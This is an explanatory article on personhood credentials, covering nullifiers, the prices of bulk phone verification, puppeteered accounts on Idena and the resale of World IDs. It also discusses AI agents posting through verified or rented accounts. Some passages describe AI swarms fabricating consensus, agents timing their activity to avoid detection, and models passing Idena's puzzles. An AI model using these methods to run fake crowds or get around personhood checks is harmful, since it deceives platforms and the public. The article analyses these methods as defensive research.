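# AI agents acting for verified humans and personhood-based defenses against synthetic influence

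## What personhood checks promise and where delegation enters

A personhood check is a test that an online service uses to confirm that an account belongs to a real person, and usually to one it has not already counted. Weak checks ask the user to retype a distorted word or enter a code sent to a mobile phone. Stronger ones ask for a passport or an iris scan. All are meant to keep one operator from posing as many people, and they have attracted new interest because AI systems now write, chat and browse well enough to pass for human.

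A service that has run a personhood check knows little about what happens to the account afterwards. The verified person can let an AI agent (software that takes actions online on someone's behalf) post through it, rent it to a stranger, or lose it to a thief. In each case the account still belongs to a real, distinct person, so the check has worked as designed. It can support the claim that nobody holds more than a few accounts, but it doesn't show that the person wrote or meant what the account posts.

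### Fake crowds and their price

A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person while its operator also runs other accounts or hides their own role. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of nine online discussion communities, defines the term more narrowly, as an account whose owner controls at least one other. It used IP addresses and session data to identify 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, an average of between two and three per operator. Accounts under the same control tended to post at the same time, in the same discussions and in a similar style, and moderators can look for these patterns.

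In a Sybil attack, one participant gains undue weight in a system by appearing as many. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, analyzed this attack in peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty computers by relying on many computers at once. One computer posing as many can control a large share of the network and defeat that safeguard. Douceur showed that the attack is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic. In practice, then, someone has to certify that two accounts belong to two people.

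Deceptive campaigns used to need people to write the posts and run the accounts, which limited their scale and quality, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) observed in *Personhood credentials*. Language models remove much of that constraint. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research in which AI tools expanded the output of propaganda without making it less credible, and produced falsehoods at low cost that readers rated as more human-like than those written by people. They warn of "swarms" of agents that coordinate autonomously and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) is more cautious about the present, noting that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use, and that a human team using AI to run several accounts is not one. But such a team can already produce the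 text for a fake crowd at almost no cost.

Accounts are the remaining expense. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, on the assumption that a phone number stands for a person. Vendors get around this check with "farms" of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes for customers, and one card can be used for hundreds of platforms. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* article that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

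The prices are low. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and photo-ID rules apply. By platform, the global average was $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X, but $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. Both messaging apps show users each other's phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

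The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* page gives a higher typical price than these figures, about 50 cents. Some verifications also fail, mostly because platforms have learned to block virtual numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Even at the 21% rate, a buyer who paid the average US price for every attempt would spend only about $1.24 per account. The index prices only a passed phone check, not a finished account with a history. In a survey of account shops, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) found one that advertised new Twitter accounts at $9 and old ones at $20. Still, a few hundred dollars buys the phone checks for a thousand American accounts, and a stronger check has to be more expensive than that to defeat.

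Phone numbers are weak evidence of personhood because they are sold in bulk. Ford (2020) argued in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that IP addresses and credit card numbers have the same fault, so a system that counts any of these as a person lets wealthy people buy extra votes. Adler and colleagues added email addresses and hardware security keys to the list. They wanted a credential limited to one per person.

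### How a personhood credential works

They propose a digital credential, limited to one per person per issuer, that proves its holder is a person without revealing who. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass for human in the physical world or break strong cryptography, which was the authors' judgment in 2024. Co-author Tobin South put the first limit this way in MIT News' *3 Questions*: "AIs can't turn up at the DMV."

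A person first enrolls with an issuer, which could be a government, a company or a nonprofit. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. It can examine existing identity documents, measure the body (as World ID does by scanning irises), or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is the weakest of these methods at catching duplicates, because a person with several separate circles of friends may get a credential through each.

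An applicant who passes may add one public key to the issuer's list of valid credentials. A public key is a long number that anyone may see, and the applicant keeps the matching secret key. The issuer can record that a passport has been used without recording which key was added with it, and can then refuse a second application that uses the same passport.

The limit applies per issuer, so a person who enrolls with three issuers has three credentials. Adler and colleagues chose this design because a single issuer would have too much power over who may take part online, and unlimited credentials would not stop anyone. They settled for a number of credentials per person small enough for services to tolerate.

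When the holder later signs up for a service, they present a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you show a red ball and a green ball to a color-blind friend who can't tell them apart. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. You can see the colors, so you can always answer correctly. Someone guessing would be right half the time, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend knows that the balls differ in color, but not which one is red. Similarly, the holder's device proves that the holder has a secret key matching some key on the issuer's list, without revealing which one.

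That alone would let one person sign up a thousand times, since every proof would look like a stranger's. The remedy is a nullifier, a one-way code that lets a service see that a credential has already been in use there without learning whose it is. Write *s* for the holder's secret key and *v* for the name of the service. The device computes

N = F(*s*, *v*)

where F is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to run backwards. The proof has to cover N as well, or the holder could simply make one up. The same person at the same service always produces the same N, so the service can keep a list of codes and count. At another service *v* is different, and the resulting code has no visible connection to the earlier one. N therefore works as a pseudonym that is good for one service only. Even if all the services and the issuer pooled their records, they could not use the codes to link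 one person's accounts across sites. The idea comes from electronic cash, where a similar code stops people from spending a digital coin twice.

The nullifier lets a service set a per-person cap, which limits how many accounts, sessions or actions one person can obtain. The service might allow one account per credential, or three. It can also make suspensions harder to evade by blocking a spammer's nullifier, because the spammer then has to find another credential instead of just buying another phone number.

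The last part of the design deals with credentials that change hands. Adler and colleagues require either an expiry date or re-authentication, a repeated check that the person using a credential is the one to whom the issuer gave it. They note that re-authentication is hard to do without collecting the information the system tries to avoid, so some issuers may prefer to let credentials expire quickly. Ordinary users seem to arrive at the same ideas. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials* and heard suggestions for periodic biometric checks and time-limited credentials. Ford's version doesn't identify people at all. They gather at public events held simultaneously, so no one can attend more than one, and each person leaves with one anonymous token that works until the next event.

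All of these measures work well against theft, because a thief cannot show up for renewal. They work less well against a willing seller, who can renew the credential and hand it over again. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that transfer is difficult to prevent, though cryptographers have found ways to make some anonymous credentials harder to pass on.

### What a valid proof leaves open

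If the system works as designed, a valid proof shows that whoever sent it had the use of a secret key on the issuer's list, and that this key has not exceeded its cap. This limits the number of accounts that one person's credentials can support, but it does not show who wrote a given post, who paid for it or whether anyone believes it. More rigorous cryptography does not solve this problem. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines Sybil-resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts, and an account that a machine runs with its owner's key could satisfy all three definitions.

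A verified account can end up speaking for someone or something other than its owner at the keyboard in three main ways. One is delegation, in which a verified person knowingly lets software act through their account or credential. A shopkeeper might have an AI assistant answer questions under her name while she serves customers. Adler and colleagues count this among the benefits of their scheme, since a credential could show that a real person stands behind an assistant. That person is the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for.

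In rental, a verified person lets someone else use their account or credential for pay. Ford warned in 2020 that an organization could secretly hire many people to attend one of his events, collect one legitimate token each, and use it as the organization wishes. He doubted that anyone could detect such deals without constant surveillance. Participants did something similar on Idena, a blockchain network that admits people who pass a puzzle test, by renting out their keys.

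Hijacking means using a real person's account, credential or name without their consent. DomainTools found a shop that sells old Reddit accounts with high "karma", a score that normally takes years of real participation to build. The firm regards such sales as near-certain evidence of theft.

Delegation and rental can be hard to tell apart, because a buyer will usually have software run a rented account, and the account's owner has agreed to that too. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics and law of AI agents, defines delegation as permission that the account holder can revoke, that covers only agreed uses and that leaves the holder responsible. Without the power to revoke, delegation starts to resemble a transfer of the account. The shopkeeper can switch her assistant off tonight, but someone who has sold their key for the month can't stop the buyer from using the account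 for the buyer's own purposes during that time.

| | Does the verified person agree? | Whose purposes does the account serve? | What does the service receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | The verified person's | A valid proof and a nullifier within the cap |
| Rental | Yes, for pay | The buyer's | A valid proof and a nullifier within the cap |
| Hijacking | No | The hijacker's | A valid proof and a nullifier within the cap |

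The last column is the same in every row because the device computes the proof from only the secret key, the issuer's public list and the name of the service. The calculation doesn't depend on who is using the device, so anyone who has the secret key will get the same nullifier. A better proof system would not help, since a zero-knowledge proof by definition reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves. This keeps the service from learning who the holder is, but also whether the holder is still the one using the key.

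A service can look at other evidence. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that forbids its verified users to hand conversations to an AI. They concede that the app may struggle to detect this if it happens after sign-up, and suggest watching for signs such as an account active at all hours. But an agent can avoid that sign by operating only at certain hours. Demanding a fresh proof before each post also helps little unless the proof requires a live body, because software with access to the key can answer the demand.

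The other hope is that agents will identify themselves. Adler and colleagues suggest that honest principals will have reason to disclose their agents, which would make failing to disclose suspicious. A service would still need a way to verify these disclosures. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no deployed standard can yet verify a delegation chain with several links, such as when a person authorizes an agent that passes part of the job to another agent.

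### Authentication farms and the cost of a rented crowd

Adler and colleagues anticipated that people would rent out their credentials. They wrote that if people can lend credentials in secret, "authentication farms" may emerge, in which people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI. There is a precedent in CAPTCHAs, the distorted-word puzzles meant to keep bots out, which bots have long forwarded to human workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues warned that with enough lending, a credential would eventually stop indicating a person at all.

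They expected farms mainly where a service lets a credential open unlimited accounts, so their main defense is a cap on accounts per credential. Someone might still have an AI run a romance scam from a single verified dating profile, but one profile will catch fewer victims than many in parallel. AI-written disinformation might also be posted from a single verified account, but it will not spread easily without other, seemingly independent accounts to amplify it.

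A cap on accounts per person is a persuasive answer to delegation, because someone who hands their own account to an agent may post more often, and perhaps more fluently, but still counts as one voice. It is a weaker answer to rental, because a buyer who rents a hundred credentials regains the accounts needed to amplify a message. The cap then affects what a fake crowd costs but does not prevent one.

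In a simple model, a buyer rents the credentials of *n* people at a price of *r* each, and the service caps each person at *k* accounts. The buyer gets at most *n* × *k* accounts and pays *n* × *r*, so each account costs at least *r* / *k*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a buyer pays 500 people $10 each and the service caps each person at two accounts. The buyer gets at most 1,000 accounts for $5,000, or $5 apiece. At the average US price in the Cambridge index, 1,000 phone verifications cost $260, so the personhood check makes the accounts about nineteen times as expensive. If the service lowers the cap to one, the same money buys 500 accounts at $10 each. But a service can undo a strict cap by accepting credentials from several issuers and applying the cap to each credential separately. With three issuers and a cap of two, a person who enrolls with all three can supply six accounts. If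 the $10 covers all six, each costs about $1.67.

Renting credentials differs from buying phone verifications in more than price. Someone buying phone verifications can get another thousand accounts by placing another order, while a renter has to find another 500 people, each of whom might refuse, talk to a journalist, or take the money and change the password. Suspensions also do more damage, because once a service blocks a nullifier, the renter can't use that person there again and must recruit a replacement. Because credentials expire, the renter has to pay *r* repeatedly rather than once. For hijacking, the buyer's cost is that of stealing a credential or buying a stolen one, and re-authentication shortens the time it stays useful.

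The model does not give a value for *r*, which matters a great deal. Adler and colleagues expected scarcity to raise it, because a person with only one credential gives up more by selling it. This seems right for someone who uses the service, but doubtful for someone who has never wanted an account there and loses nothing by renting out the right to one, especially where ten dollars is a good day's pay. DomainTools found a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts for about $3.20 each, in a range that included accounts marked as "real-name verified", which the firm took to mean that they had passed China's national ID check. The advertisement does not prove that any accounts were sold, but if the offer was genuine, a check against a national identity register had raised the price of an account to only a few dollars.

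## Idena and the people paid to prove they were human

The rental price *r* in the model above is normally hidden in private deals, but Idena provides a partial record of it. Idena is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read, and its founders wanted to give every person one vote and an equal share of the rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) uses this ledger to trace Idena's history from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022, when 23 operators controlled at least 40% of its accounts.

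Computers called nodes maintain a blockchain by voting on which transactions to record, and they earn new coins for this work. On Bitcoin, a node's earnings depend on its computing power, and on many other networks they depend on how many coins its owner has deposited, so wealthier people can gain more influence. Idena instead required a verified human account behind each node. It presents the IDNA coins that members earn as a form of universal basic income.

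### Six puzzles in two minutes

Members prove they are human at a ceremony held every one to three weeks, less often as the network grows. Idena's *FAQ* sets out the rules. At 15:00 UTC, everyone who wants to gain or keep an account receives six picture puzzles and has less than two minutes to solve them. Each puzzle, or "flip", shows the same four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. In one flip, someone mixes flour with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Members make the flips themselves from pairs of random keywords, and the answer most of them agree on counts as correct. To pass, a participant needs a score of 60% in the current session and 75% over the last ten.

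The puzzles test whether a participant is human, and the shared start time makes it hard for one person to hold several accounts, since few people can take the test twice in the same two minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a few quick solvers managed two accounts and very few managed three. Idena doesn't ask for a name, a document or a body scan, but members have to repeat the test every period and lose their accounts if they miss too many ceremonies.

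Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating accounts this way up to May 2022. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review that Berman co-wrote, put human accuracy on flips at 95% and that of teams using AI at 60–76%. The gap has since narrowed. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models available in 2024 on flips from Idena's early ceremonies. The best single model got 77.9% right and a combination of fifteen got 85.2%, against 95.3% for people. Both AI scores exceed the 75% that Idena requires. In August 2022 Idena added visual noise to the pictures to hinder image recognition, so current flips may be harder for software than the ones in the test. But models have improved a lot since 2024, and the puzzles probably no longer keep bots out. The operators who controlled much of the network by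 May 2022 had relied on people rather than bots.

### Why the stake stopped sales but not rental

Idena's designers expected members to try selling their accounts, so the protocol locks 20% of everything an account earns as a stake, which the holder can withdraw only by terminating the account. A member can sell an account by giving the buyer a copy of its secret key, but the buyer can't tell whether the seller has kept another copy. A seller who has can then terminate the account and take the stake as well as the sale price. The buyer also has to find someone to pass the next ceremony. Idena states on its home page that an identity "can not be bought and sold", and Ohlhaver and colleagues agree that the stake held back sales during the years they studied.

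The stake didn't prevent rental because an operator could set up the account, keep the key, and pay someone to turn up and solve six puzzles. Without the key, that person couldn't reach the stake. Repeating the test every few weeks didn't help either, because the same person came back each time. Some participants took the test through modified versions of Idena's software that hid the key from them, and the change log of one version mentions removing "dangerous buttons".

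Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. They call a participant who doesn't know the key exists a "strong" puppet, and one who has the key but doesn't understand its purpose a "semi-strong" puppet. A semi-strong puppet could still empty the account, and operators sometimes complained to the Idena community that somebody had stolen "their" coins.

Idena's designers had considered paid test-takers, and gave two reasons why an attacker could not simply hire them through a service like Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The attacker would have to coordinate a large number of people in the same two minutes, and the workers might prefer to validate their own accounts. But the coordination proved feasible. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the test, or found others to take it, for pay in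 local currency. To benefit from their own accounts, workers had to know what an account earned and be able to collect it. Collecting it required an invitation, a computer that ran day and night, regular software updates and a way to turn IDNA into rubles or rupiah. Operators argued that they were providing these services to willing customers, and for some participants that may have been true.

Ohlhaver and colleagues put an account's reward at only about $2 to $14 per period in the run-up to the crisis. From January 2020 to May 2022, the median was $14 and the highest was $98. Only the operators know how much of an account's reward went to the person behind it. The researchers estimate the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators confirmed that they paid people. At those rates, half an hour of work would have cost about $0.36 in Indonesia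 or $1.09 in Russia. Unless the coin price was very low, an operator could pay several times the local wage and still keep most of the reward, before the cost of running a node for each account.

### Pools come into the open

The first warning sign appeared on the ledger, where groups of accounts were sending their unlocked coins to a single address at the same moment. The coins then went to exchanges instead of coming back. In December 2020 Idena's team put watermarks on the puzzle pages to alert puppets to what they were doing, but this had little effect. Expelling the known pools would only have led operators to hide better, so in March 2021 the community decided to make the pools visible with a feature it named delegation.

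Delegation on Idena meant assigning an account to a pool, where all the accounts shared one node. It did not involve software agents. Without the account's secret key, the pool's operator received the 80% of rewards that the protocol did not lock, and could terminate the account and take its stake. In exchange, the pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained.

The feature also made pools much cheaper to run. Ohlhaver and colleagues write the profit of a pool with *a* accounts before delegation as

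P = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

where *c* is what an account earns from the ceremony, *m* is what it earns from keeping the ledger, *t* is the cost of the participant's time and *n* is the cost of a node. After delegation it became

P = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

because one node now served everyone. midenaio (2022), in *IIP-5*, one of a series of proposals for changing Idena's rules, put the cost of a node at $7 to $10 a month. At that price, an operator with 500 accounts on 500 nodes would have saved roughly $3,500 to $5,000 a month by delegating.

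Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022, and most of the growth came from large pools. Independent members' earnings no longer covered the cost of a node, so they either joined a pool or switched their nodes off.

### Inferring who held the keys

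A pool's size doesn't prove that its operator controls its accounts. A family might share a node, and delegation let them do so without sharing keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore looked for signs that operators still held keys they no longer needed. They manually checked the records of all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, supposedly separate people made the same transaction, such as joining the pool or terminating their accounts, at the same moment or one right after another.

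The transfers also made little sense if the members were independent. Accounts gave the operator coins they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them, and their stakes went to the operator after termination. Operators kept the rewards and often sent them to an exchange. Two pools only partly fit this pattern. One belonged to a larger network with complicated internal transfers. The other was Egyptian, and its operator had posted a video showing children taking part. The authors couldn't tell whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

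Transfers between pools then showed that some had the same operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022 these were less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities, but they controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and the distribution of about 24% of the rewards. These were a Russian business with five pools, an Indonesian operator whose single pool grew to more than 1,400 accounts, and a still unknown owner with five pools.

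This is strong evidence that one party held many people's keys, but weaker evidence of what those people knew. Someone might hand over a key willingly, much as people leave their coins with an exchange. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this explains the large pools, partly because they saw no advertisements for such a service, no lawsuits and no complaints from members whose operator had cheated them. However, they had not searched the community's channels systematically, and a person who earned a dollar or two had little reason to sue, or to complain in a forum they may never have heard of. The operators' own statements are better evidence. Two operators, from Russia and Indonesia, ran about 14% of the network's accounts and confirmed that they paid people to take the test.

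The 40% is a minimum estimate of shared control. It leaves out 84 pools with between 15 and 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network, and the method can't detect an operator who kept accounts outside any pool. The 0.6% is also less certain than it looks, because an account outside a pool may not have been a separate entity. For the period before March 2021, when no pools were visible, the paper relies on anecdotes, private messages and a few transaction patterns.

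Two of the paper's three authors, Nikulin and Berman, hold Idena coins, and Nikulin is also a founder. Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the paper. The concentration figures are more credible because coin holders had little to gain from publishing that operators had captured nearly half the rewards. Their claim that the puzzles kept out bots calls for more caution because it reflects well on the design and the paper doesn't test it.

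### The crisis and the shrinking network

By May 2022 the large pools were undermining the network. Operators sold their coins as soon as they earned them, which pushed down the price, and independent members had less and less reason to stay. There was also a danger that operators would take their accounts out of the pools, regain a separate vote for each one and seize control. For the moment, the rule of one vote per pool prevented this. Large pools had 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes, while accounts outside any pool had about 89% of the votes. Members outside the pools used their votes to change how the network paid people.

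The new rules tied rewards to money. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) had proposed them that March. Members could add coins to their stakes and would earn rewards in proportion to the stake raised to the power of 0.9. A stake of 10,000 coins therefore earns about 63 times as much as a stake of 100, and an account with almost no stake earns almost nothing from this part of the system. An operator with hundreds of paid strangers had to put money behind each of them to keep earning.

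In July, midenaio extended the formula to the rewards for keeping the ledger. In a model of one period, the change raised the income of people running their own nodes from about 28,000 to 110,000 IDNA and reduced the income of pools with more than 50 accounts from about 241,000 to 164,000 IDNA.

The large pools disappeared over the following months, and by June 2023 the network had shrunk to 1,639 identities, about a tenth of its peak. It isn't clear how much of that decline was puppets leaving and how much was ordinary members giving up. In *IIP-11*, midenaio (2023) warned that an attacker could still pay people to attend ceremonies and run separate nodes. The remedy was to ignore votes from any account with a stake below a threshold, 323 IDNA at the time, so a network that began with one vote per person now required a deposit to vote. More than half of all accounts fell short, although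 most of those already had no separate vote because they were new or belonged to a pool.

Human Passport is a service that combines several kinds of evidence into a score for whether a user is a unique human. In *Stamp Re-weight* (2026), it announced that it had dropped Idena because of "low activity and verification issues".

### Bots, puppets and collusion

Idena's cap on accounts per person seems to have held throughout. If the estimates are right, its 15,778 accounts belonged to nearly as many people. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this *de jure* Sybil resistance, which means filtering out bots so that each account has its own human. Idena lacked *de facto* Sybil resistance, which means also filtering out humans who act like programmable bots because someone else decides what their accounts do.

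The authors also claim that nobody can separate the problem of puppets from that of collusion. A puppet's choices follow those of someone with more information and control. But members of a cooperative who give their keys to a trusted organizer also act in unison, and their transactions can look exactly the same. The two differ in what each person knows, whether they can hold the organizer to account, and who gets the money, none of which appears on the ledger. A cooperative can also turn into puppeteering if its members stop paying attention.

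An authority could ban the bad groups and keep the good ones only by monitoring people's private dealings, which the authors consider worse than collusion. They would rather limit the influence of any group that acts together, whatever its reasons. They suggest, for example, giving more prominence to proposals supported by people who usually disagree.

The practical half of this argument is convincing. Some cryptographers have proposed a proof that whoever uses a key can use it freely, so that a voter can't credibly promise a vote to a buyer. Such a proof would have been useless on Idena against an operator who had held the key since registration, because the operator could use the key freely.

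The broader claim is harder to accept. Ohlhaver and colleagues extend collusion to people who think alike because they follow the same sources of information, a definition that would include most political parties. A person who agrees with a campaign is in a different position from one whose account votes for it with a key they have never seen. The researchers relied on this difference when they tested for shared keys, so it must be at least partly detectable. It may become harder to detect, though. They point out that Idena's operators faced no penalty for getting caught and had no obvious reason to cover their tracks.

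Idena's rule of one vote per pool reduced the weight of coordinated accounts without anyone having to decide which pools were exploitative. It worked because operators declared their pools to avoid the cost of running hundreds of nodes. Someone running 500 accounts on a social network would gain nothing by declaring them as a group.

### How far this carries over to social media

Idena paid people to verify, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying its history to other systems. An account earned coins even if nobody had a use for it, so an operator could recruit 500 people without a single customer. A credential that pays nothing is worth renting only when somebody wants to use the account. Without a reward, there should be fewer permanent farms and fewer people trying to join them.

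Demand from buyers could make up for this. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an undated essay that describes the puppeteer attack, compares the cost C(*n*) of obtaining *n* extra credentials with their value V(*n*) to a particular attacker, who will acquire the number that maximizes V(*n*) − C(*n*). In the essay's example, an oil company has more to gain than most from swinging a vote on energy policy. The essay's guess at the cost is about $20 a month for each Idena account.

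An operator who only wanted coins could not profitably pay the person behind an Idena account more than the account earned, but a political buyer has no such limit. At $14 each, the median reward of an Idena account, 1,000 verified people would cost $14,000 per period, which is a lot for a prankster but very little for a government or a national campaign.

The essay also notes that a rented credential becomes more valuable with every service that accepts it, while the cost of obtaining it stays the same. A platform that adopts a popular credential therefore can't judge the credential's security just by looking at its own users, because a buyer may already have rented the same people's credentials to deceive another service. Renting a credential that lasts for a year could also take less organization than renting did on Idena, because the operator would need each person's help only once a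 year. Idena operators had to get hundreds of people in front of a screen during the same two minutes every few weeks.

Using the accounts on a social network would be harder, however, because they would have to post, find readers and avoid suspension, while Idena's puppets never had to persuade anyone. A language model can write the posts, but the operator loses a verified person with each suspension.

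Pools would probably also be harder to detect on a social network. Ohlhaver and colleagues could find them on Idena because the same public ledger recorded both the accounts' actions and the movement of money. A social network can see when its users log in and what they post, but not a cash payment or a transfer through another company's app. Nullifiers would also make it harder to follow a group of rented credentials from one platform to the next.

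## World ID, resold accounts and agents that carry proof of a human

Idena tested its members every few weeks, whereas World ID scans a person's irises once and issues a credential they can keep using. This is far more convenient, but it gives the credential more time to end up with someone else. The project behind World ID is called World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded it with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania, according to Unchained. In 2026 World began letting people attach their World ID to AI agents, so it now has to discourage people from lending their credential to strangers while helping them lend it to software.

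### From an iris scan to a proof

People enroll at an Orb, a ball-shaped device that photographs their eyes and face. Software turns the iris images into an iris code, a string of digits that describes the pattern. World then checks whether the code matches an earlier one, without keeping the codes in one database. As the identity company Dock explains, it uses distributed storage and multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them having the full input. To share the number 42 among three computers, for example, you could give them 10, 75 and −43. None of them can work out the total from its own number, but together they can still calculate with it.

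This protects the codes only under certain conditions. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a design for a similar system, notes that World's published protocol assumes that most of the computers' operators don't collude and that all of them follow the rules, so it doesn't cover an operator who deliberately returns a wrong answer. The paper also describes a timing problem that any such system has to rule out, in which one person opens two enrollments at once, both searches correctly find no earlier entry, and both enrollments produce a credential. The researchers reproduced this on a model of another system and didn't test it on World's.

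World uses irises because a uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, and small error rates add up. If a matcher mistakes two strangers for the same person with probability *f*, and *N* people have enrolled, the chance that it wrongly rejects the next newcomer is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

assuming the errors are independent. With 18 million people enrolled and an error rate of one in ten million, the system would turn away about 83% of honest newcomers. At one in a billion, it would turn away about 2%. A stricter matcher makes fewer of these mistakes but lets more genuine duplicates through. When Wang and colleagues tested face matching on posed photographs, people who changed their expression or covered part of their face got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts, and in 4.6% at a stricter setting. World therefore uses the iris to count people and the face only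 to recognize someone who has already enrolled.

World told Forrester for *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* that the Orb deletes its images after the scan and that the credential is stored on the person's phone. When a service asks for proof, the user scans a code with the app and approves the request. The app then produces a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier of the kind described earlier. According to a copy of the project's white paper hosted by World DAO, the proof can also include a "signal", such as the user's choice in a vote. A service could use the signal to tie a proof to a particular message.

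By its own count, World had verified nearly 18 million humans in more than 160 countries as of March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The figure counts people who enrolled, some of whom may no longer use or control their credential.

World built this network by offering people cryptocurrency for a scan (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). That probably attracted many people who wanted the coins but had no use for the credential, so they would lose nothing by selling it. Regulators have objected for other reasons. The High Court of Kenya ruled that World had collected biometric data there illegally in 2023, and Spain ordered World to delete the iris data it had collected there. Deletion protects privacy but leaves a gap in the uniqueness check, because the system can't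 recognize a returning person whose code it no longer has. Unless World also cancels the old credential, that person could enroll a second time.

### Weaker tiers without an iris scan

Many World app users have never been verified by an Orb, and they can prove much less. Biometric Update lists three levels of assurance, from lowest to highest: a selfie check, an official ID and the Orb's "Human" level. In October 2026, World made its separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries and described the options by what they prove. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported that only Proof of Human shows that someone is a unique person, and that it still requires an Orb. Proof of Presence uses a quick phone check, and Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age or nationality from government credentials.

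A selfie check can catch a script that has nobody at the phone, but it can't support a strict per-person cap on a network of millions, for the reasons that led World to choose irises. An older "Device" level, listed in Worldcoin's *Verification Levels*, a 2025 version of the project's documentation, was even weaker. It checked only whether the device was unique, so someone with ten phones could presumably pass ten times.

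World is open-sourcing its protocol so that any app can use it to authenticate people, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A large social network that required Orb verification would shut out nearly all of its users, because the 18 million people who have it are about 0.2% of the world's population. If the network also accepted selfies, anyone creating fake accounts in bulk would use those instead, and the price of an iris-verified credential would no longer matter.

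### Reports of resale

Evidence that people sell World IDs goes back to 2023, when news reports described iris scans offered for under $30. Because the sellers were advertising scans, these offers concerned the strongest tier. An advertisement doesn't prove a sale, but World replied that it had seen a few hundred cases, which makes the reports hard to dismiss as rumor.

The size of the trade is much less certain. World noticed a few hundred cases, but a transfer between two willing people is hard to detect. The buyers' motives are also unclear. World was giving coins to people who enrolled, so a buyer could have profited from the coins without opening an account on another service, much as Idena's operators did. The reports are good evidence that some people will sell an iris-verified credential for a small sum, but they don't show that anyone used a purchased credential to post.

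A 2026 allegation put the price of listed World accounts as low as $0.50. That is about twice the average price of an American phone verification, while $30 is more than a hundred times the phone price. If $0.50 bought a working iris-verified credential, the Orb would add almost nothing to the cost of creating fake accounts. But the price doesn't establish that the accounts had passed an Orb check. Anyone can download the app and obtain the weaker proofs, so a cheap account may never have held Proof of Human. A listing also doesn't show that the account still works or that anybody bought it. A test purchase, like the ones the Cambridge researchers made of phone verifications, could show which tier was for sale.

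In the rental model from the first section, a thousand accounts capped at one per person cost $500 at the lower of these two prices and $30,000 at the higher, which is still a small sum for a national campaign.

### Checking that the owner is still there

World's white paper says that a World ID should be "personbound", meaning that only the individual who received it can use it, and that authentication plays a critical role in preventing people from selling or stealing one. According to a copy at World DAO, the white paper leaves the choice of authentication method to the service because stronger methods are less convenient. In 2025, an ordinary Orb proof didn't include such a check. The documentation from that year listed a separate level called "Orb+" as "coming soon", which would verify that the person performing an action was the one who had visited the Orb.

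The simplest method is Face Auth. The phone stores a face image from the Orb visit, takes a new selfie, and compares the two. Keeping everything on the phone is good for privacy, but it means the service has to trust the phone. A thief with an ordinary handset would fail the check, but someone who had altered the app or fed it a false camera image might pass. Wang and colleagues assume in their own design that the user's phone may change, replay or replace anything it handles. Idena's operators used modified software to keep participants away from their keys.

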